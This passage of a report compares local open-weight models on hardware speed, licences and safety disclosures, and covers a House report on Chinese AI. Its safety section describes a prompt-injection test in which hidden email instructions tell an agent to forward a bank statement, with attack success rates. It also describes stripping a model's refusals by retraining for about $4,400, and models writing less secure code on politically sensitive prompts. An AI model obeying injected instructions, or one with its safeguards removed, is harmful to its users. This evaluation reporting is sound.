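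The smaller differences in the table are less reliable. The Dell and the Corsair ran Linux with prompts of 8,192 tokens. The ASUS and the MSI ran Windows, and StorageReview's reviews of them don't give the prompt length.

AMD reports up to 24.5 tokens per second for Qwen3.8-27B on a mini PC with its Ryzen AI Max+ 395 chip. AMD calls the result preliminary and used MTP with four guesses at a time, so the figure doesn't show that the chip is faster than the Corsair's card. AMD's figure for Glimmer on the same chip is up to 24 tokens per second, according to Notebookcheck. The chip also comes in a portable computer, the ASUS ROG Flow Z13, which Tom's Guide lists first in *These are the 7 best AI laptops we've tested*.

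Different software can make the GB10 several times as fast. OpenZeka's *Qwen3.8-27B on DGX Spark*, a company tutorial, reports 48 tokens per second for one request, using SGLang and the DFlash2 drafter. With parallel requests, vLLM seems to be much faster than llama.cpp. Classmethod's *I tried running Meta's open-weight Muse Glimmer 30B on DGX Spark* reports that Glimmer generated 11.7 tokens per second in vLLM for one request and 88.6 in total for eight. The Dell reached only 35.3 with Qwen in llama.cpp, though its long prompts probably took up some of the time. vLLM is less convenient for occasional use because it took 371 seconds to start and give its first response, compared with 15 for llama.cpp.

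### Why mixture-of-experts models suit these machines better

Computers with unified memory have plenty of room for weights but read them slowly. A mixture-of-experts model suits these computers better than a dense one because they read only a small part of its weights for each token.

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* compares dense and mixture-of-experts models on an M4 Max. A dense model with 70 billion parameters at four bits requires reading about 40 GB per token and generates 8 to 12 tokens per second. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion of them for each token, and it generates 40 to 60 tokens per second, about five times as many. Tom's Guide praises the ROG Flow Z13 for running a 120-billion-parameter model, but a laptop that runs a mixture-of-experts model of that size comfortably can still be slow with a dense 27-billion-parameter model.

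By the same arithmetic, Alibaba's newer Qwen4-35B-A3B should be faster on these machines. At 4.8 bits per weight, its 35 billion weights would take up 21 GB, somewhat more than Qwen3.8-27B, but the computer would read only the three billion active weights, or 1.8 GB, for each token. At 400 GB/s, the theoretical limit is about 220 tokens per second, compared with 24 for a 17 GB dense model. Real speeds would be far below 220, because other overheads matter more when there is less data to read.

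Glimmer's dense design suits a fast graphics card with limited memory. A 128 GB computer has more memory but is slower, so its owner may do better with a larger mixture-of-experts model.

### How long an answer takes

Suppose the answer is 1,000 tokens long, or about 750 words. The wait is the number of tokens divided by the speed. At 14 tokens per second:

```
answer only:                       1,000 / 14 =  71 seconds
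with 10,000 tokens of reasoning:  11,000 / 14 = 786 seconds, or 13 minutes
```

The table shows the same calculation for the other measured speeds. The calculation leaves out the time needed to read the prompt and assumes a constant speed.

| Model and machine | Tokens per second | Answer only | Answer with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, Dell with GB10 | 11.0 | 91 s | 17 min |
| Qwen3.8-27B, Mac Studio in Ollama | 14.0 | 71 s | 13 min |
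| Qwen3.8-27B, Corsair V20C | 19.8 | 51 s | 9 min |
| Qwen3.8-27B, Ryzen AI Max+ 395 with MTP | 24.5 | 41 s | 7 min |
| Glimmer, M4 Max MacBook | 23.7 | 42 s | 8 min |
| Glimmer, M5 Max MacBook with DFlash | 50.2 | 20 s | 4 min |
| Glimmer, RTX 5090 with DFlash | 233.4 | 4 s | 47 s |

Without reasoning, even the slowest machine generates text faster than the five or six tokens per second that a person reads at 250 words a minute, so the user can start reading immediately and never has to wait for more text. With 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the Dell's user waits 15 minutes before the answer begins. That amount is not extreme for Qwen3.8-27B at its default effort, since Willison's 21-minute drawing used more than twice as many reasoning tokens. On these machines, lowering the reasoning effort can save more time than buying a faster chip.

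Long prompts add a further delay. The M4 Max running Glimmer in Core AI processes prompts at 269 tokens per second, so a 10,000-token document takes 37 seconds before any reasoning starts. A 100,000-token contract would take more than six minutes, even if the speed didn't fall as the context grew.

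## Licences, safety checks and what each company gains

Alibaba and Meta each give away their small model with hardly any conditions and put commercial limits on their large one. They differ more on safety. Meta published a short risk assessment with Muse Glimmer, while Alibaba seems to have published none for Qwen3.8-27B.

### What the licences allow

Both small models are released under Apache 2.0, a standard licence for free software. It lets anyone use, change and sell the model without asking, paying or publishing their changes. A small firm could, for example, build a tax assistant on either model and sell it under its own name. Anyone who passes on copies must include the licence text, keep the copyright notices and mark the files they changed. The licence also covers patents that the company holds on its work, but users who sue, claiming that the model infringes a patent, lose that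 cover. It gives no right to use the company's trademarks and no warranty.

The licence covers only what the companies released, which doesn't include the training data. Artificial Analysis takes such gaps into account in its Openness Index. Glimmer scores 44, the same as the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.2, and higher than Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which had a stricter licence.

Alibaba wrote a separate licence for Qwen3.8-Max, its 2.4-trillion-parameter model. According to eWeek, a business that offers Max to customers as a hosted model or as an "AI work assistant" needs an additional licence from Alibaba once its total revenue passes $50 million in any 12 consecutive months. Internal use is exempt, as are some single-purpose tools and tools unrelated to productivity. A bank with billions in revenue could therefore run Max for its own staff without asking Alibaba.

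*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes the threshold slightly differently, as revenue from the product built on Max. The difference matters to a large cloud company that earns little from Max. The article also says products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must credit the model.

| Model | Licence | Main commercial limit |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | Apache 2.0 | None |
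| Qwen3.8-27B | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen3.8-Max licence | Separate licence for hosting and assistant businesses above $50 million a year |
| Llama models | Llama Community License | Separate licence for companies with 700 million monthly users or more |
| Muse Spark Open | Muse Model License | "Limited commercial terms" |

Alibaba's earlier open models used Apache 2.0, but Qwen describes the Max-licensed model as the first open release of a Max-class model. Developers therefore gained restricted access to something they couldn't download before, so the news site Forkast's claim that Alibaba abandoned Apache 2.0 is only partly fair.

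### Meta's return to open weights

Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years, but when it announced the first Muse model in *Introducing Muse Spark* on 8 April 2026, it kept the weights private. In May, Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said Spark was unsuitable for open release. By August, Meta had released Glimmer, and Wang was promising an open version of Muse Spark 1.2.

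Meta kept the promise about two months later, on 15 October, when its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the weights. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this is the promised model. Muse Spark Open is a mixture-of-experts model with 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion per token. Meta also advertises it for home use, but on two Mac Studios with up to 512 GB of memory each.

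Meta has not released the weights of every Muse model. AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Meta released a more capable model, Muse Wonder, three days before Spark Open. AiSeek counts Spark Open as the second open model in the Muse series, after Glimmer, so Wonder's weights were still private.

### Why the companies give models away

One explanation is that free models attract developers who later become paying customers. eWeek interprets Alibaba's two licences this way. In its view, the 27B gets individuals and small firms to build on Qwen, and those that outgrow the 27B pay for Max, either through Alibaba's cloud at $2 per million input tokens or under a negotiated licence.

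eWeek takes this too far when it concludes that every successful business eventually pays. By its own account, companies that use Max internally don't need a separate licence. A developer who outgrows the 27B can also switch to another company's model, since most inference engines and agents work with many models. The free model probably does bring Alibaba some customers, but eWeek gives no figures for how many make the move.

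There is better evidence that Alibaba wants to sell cloud services. On its page for the Max weights, Alibaba recommends the hosted version, which adds image input, a million-token context by default and built-in tools. The $50 million threshold also applies to companies that host models for others, which are the most likely to compete with Alibaba's cloud. Forkast reads the licence as an attempt to control anyone who builds a rival service on Alibaba's technology. Alibaba's own AI services business is already large. Alibaba Cloud quotes chief executive Eddie Wu as expecting annual recurring revenue from model and application services to pass 10 billion yuan, about $1.4 billion, in the June quarter. That figure doesn't show how much of the revenue comes from people who first tried a free model.

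Meta earns its money from advertising, while companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic depend on selling access to their models. Constellation Research argues that Meta can use free models to put pressure on these companies. If a free model is good enough for a task, fewer customers will pay a closed provider for it. This is plausible for routine work, but Glimmer is too weak to replace the best closed models. Spark Open is a more serious competitor, though its commercial terms limit how much pressure hosting companies can apply with it.

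Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave a political reason in an essay published with Glimmer. He argued that the United States and its allies should lead in open models, and that spreading AI widely gives individuals more power. He also asked for looser American rules on training data and distillation, which would benefit Meta directly. His argument may still be sincere, but an American company has a stronger case for such changes if it publishes open models itself.

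### What Meta and Alibaba published about safety

Meta said in its launch text, reprinted by IT-Online, that it evaluated Glimmer under its Advanced AI Scaling Framework and assessed it for open-weight release "across all relevant categories". The framework contains Meta's rules for handling severe risks from its models.

The model card describes a more limited assessment. Meta says Glimmer doesn't count as "Frontier AI" under the framework because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. The company rated it anyway "as a matter of prudence", and put the risk at moderate or lower in three areas: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control over the model. Meta tested Glimmer itself only for chemical and biological risks, and inferred the other two ratings from those it had given the more capable Muse Spark 1.0, which were the same.

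The inference is reasonable as far as ability goes, since a weaker model should be less useful to an attacker. But a risk rating can also depend on how people access the model. The ratings in Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, which covers another version of Spark, apply to a chat service inside Meta's own app. Meta can filter requests and block users there, but not on someone's home computer. If Meta rated Muse Spark 1.0 the same way, that rating is weaker evidence about the risk of a model that anyone can download.

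The card also includes results from two tests that matter to anyone who gives an agent access to private files. CI Memories checks whether an assistant shares personal information with the wrong people. For example, an agent writing to a landlord may need to mention the user's job but shouldn't mention a medical diagnosis. Siren AgentDojo hides instructions in the material an agent reads, such as an email telling it to forward a bank statement to a stranger. The other three rows test biological knowledge and laboratory problem-solving, where a high score could mean the model is better able to help someone make a weapon. Lower scores are safer in all five rows.

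| Test | Muse Glimmer | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma4-31B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CI Memories, violations | 26.4 | 53.4 | 12.1 | – |
| Siren AgentDojo, successful attacks | 28.4 | 40.3 | 25.6 | – |
| MBCT | 41.5 | 45.9 | 50.6 | 58.9 |
| HPCT | 52.3 | 48.7 | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| VCT | 37.0 | 33.7 | 43.5 | 48.0 |

The biology results support the decision to release Glimmer. Google's Gemma, which people could already download, scored higher on all three tests, so Glimmer gave potential attackers little that they didn't have. But in the agent tests, more than a quarter of the hidden instructions worked on Glimmer, which is a serious weakness in a program that reads a user's email.

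Meta recommends adding safeguards around Glimmer. It says it tested the model for common uses, such as chatbots, with filters on the prompts and answers. Someone who only downloads the weights and runs them in llama.cpp doesn't have those filters.

Alibaba has disclosed much less. Its card for the Max weights gives results on 31 benchmarks but no safety tests or risk ratings. Alibaba may have tested its models privately, as most large developers do. The closest public evidence on Qwen3.8-27B is Meta's testing of its predecessor, Qwen3.6-27B, which did worst of the three small models on both agent tests. Those results are a reason for caution, but they were produced by a competitor and cover an older model, so they don't establish how safe Qwen3.8-27B is.

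Meta says it added safety training for Muse Spark Open because of the particular risks of open weights, and that the model met the framework's requirements for release. On launch day, Meta published detailed results in the model card and said the full evaluation report would follow.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

A company that finds a dangerous fault in a hosted model can fix it for everyone or switch the model off. With open weights, it can only delete its own download page, which doesn't affect the copies people already have. Apache 2.0 also grants its rights irrevocably, so the company can't withdraw permission from people who follow the terms.

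Modified versions make a recall even less realistic. The hosting company Qubrid counts 160 compressed versions of Glimmer made by other people, each with its own downloads.

Anyone who has the weights can also train the safeguards away. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes how someone cut the refusal rate of a model made by the Chinese company Zhipu from about 95% to between 3% and 6%, at an estimated cost of $4,400. Glimmer and Qwen3.8-27B are weaker than that model at cyberattacks, but they are also smaller, so retraining them takes less computing power and removing their safeguards would probably cost less. A developer therefore has to judge an open model by what it can do without its safeguards.

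### How widely people use the models

Glimmer had more than 609,000 downloads in its first month, according to Qubrid. Alibaba's page for the Max weights showed 3,832 downloads in a month, as expected for a model that few organisations can run. That count excludes the many more people who use Max through hosting services.

Even a successful small model adds little to a company's total downloads. Glimmer's downloads in its first month equal about 0.3% of the 227 million that Hugging Face counted for Meta in 2026. Alibaba's 3 billion downloads are spread over more than 460 models, according to Wallstreetcn, an average of about 6.5 million each, so part of its lead over Meta comes from the number of models it publishes.

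Downloads are also a poor measure of use. An automated system may download the same file every time it starts, and a company can serve thousands of customers from a single download. Airbnb, for example, runs customised Qwen models that handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

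### The House report on Chinese models

The Airbnb figures come from a report that two Republican committee chairs in the US House of Representatives, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published on 20 November. It also examines the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) summarised the report for The Record, a cybersecurity news site, in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. The chairs found that American companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good. Bot Mutiny adds that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading repository over the previous year, and that the best American open model came tenth in the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed.

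The chairs compare the situation to Huawei, the Chinese maker of network equipment. American carriers bought its equipment because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argues that AI models could be harder to remove, because people can adapt and rename them and build them into other products without disclosing their origin. Anysphere, for example, built Composer 2 on a model from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI, and the public learned of this only when an outside developer identified the base model.

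DoorDash's evidence fits the Huawei comparison less well. The company had made substantial use of 25 Chinese model families, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing and running costs for each. It estimated that replacing one of them, which is part of a larger system, could take up to six months, but it could drop most of the others almost immediately. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid any Chinese developer, so both are counterexamples to the theory that free models reliably turn large users into paying customers.

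The report says that China has begun to make money from its open models, and cites new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate. Qwen3.8-Max fits that description, but so do Meta's models. Forkast notes that Llama's licence had a limit of 700 million users, and Muse Spark Open has its own commercial terms. A company can want payment from its biggest users without a government strategy. The chairs have stronger evidence for a state strategy, such as a directive from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence".

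The security risk also depends on more than where the model comes from. The committees accept that running a Chinese model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China, and running it at home offline removes that risk. The remaining concern is how the model behaves. Bot Mutiny notes that the report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. The report also warns that attackers can use powerful open models, and describes how attackers broke into South Korean banks with a tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Any equally capable open model, including an American one, would carry that risk.

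The committees examined whether American organisations must choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones, according to the announcement of the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). The chairs make 12 recommendations. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow process for exceptions. They also want an "AI bill of materials", which would list the models inside a product, and a national effort to build American open models. None of these proposals would stop someone from running Qwen3.8-27B on a home computer.

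#### Replies

None of the three companies immediately answered The Record's request for comment. Their earlier replies to the investigation were cautious. According to Enterprise DNA, Airbnb said its AI work ran "overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that it used a limited number of Chinese ones through approved American providers. Quartz (2026) reported that DoorDash said it looked forward to discussing how it uses AI safely.

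Chinese objections also came before the report. *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted industry experts who called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. In September, three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale, a charge that the House report repeats. China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless and described distillation as a common and neutral technique (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

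The dispute over distillation is mainly about permission. Meta distilled Glimmer from its own model. The American agencies allege that Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect answers from other companies' models. Calling distillation a neutral technique doesn't address the allegation.

Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, supported the report and told The Record that companies will ignore security to save money. Zuckerberg had argued in August against restricting access to foreign open models, saying that restrictions would leave people with worse AI and give a few companies more control over it. He and the chairs agree that the US needs better open models of its own. Glimmer is an American open model, but it scores well below Qwen3.8-27B in independent tests, so it doesn't yet give companies a strong reason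 to switch.

### Newer models

Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B in early December, again under Apache 2.0. The usual 4-bit download is 35 GB, much more than the name suggests, because the model also has a 20-billion-parameter lookup table of word pairs and triples. InsiderLLM's *Qwen 4 35B-A3B Is Here* reports that this table, 11.5 GB of the download, can stay in ordinary memory or on a fast disk. The rest fits on a 24 GB RTX 3090, where the model generates about 127 tokens per second, three times the 42 that Bartlett measured for Qwen3.8-27B on the same kind of card without speculative decoding.

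The new model also runs on a 12 GB RTX 3060, at about 34 tokens per second with some of its experts in ordinary memory. Qwen3.8-27B's usual 4-bit build doesn't fit on that card. Speed still depends heavily on the settings. When InsiderLLM forced the lookup table onto the RTX 3090, using a 1-bit build so that everything would fit, speed fell from 139 to about two tokens per second. These tests measured only speed, so they don't show whether Qwen4-35B-A3B is as good as the dense 27B at coding or other work.

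Meta doesn't appear to have released another small model since Glimmer. Its only other open Muse model, Spark Open, has about 27 times as many parameters.
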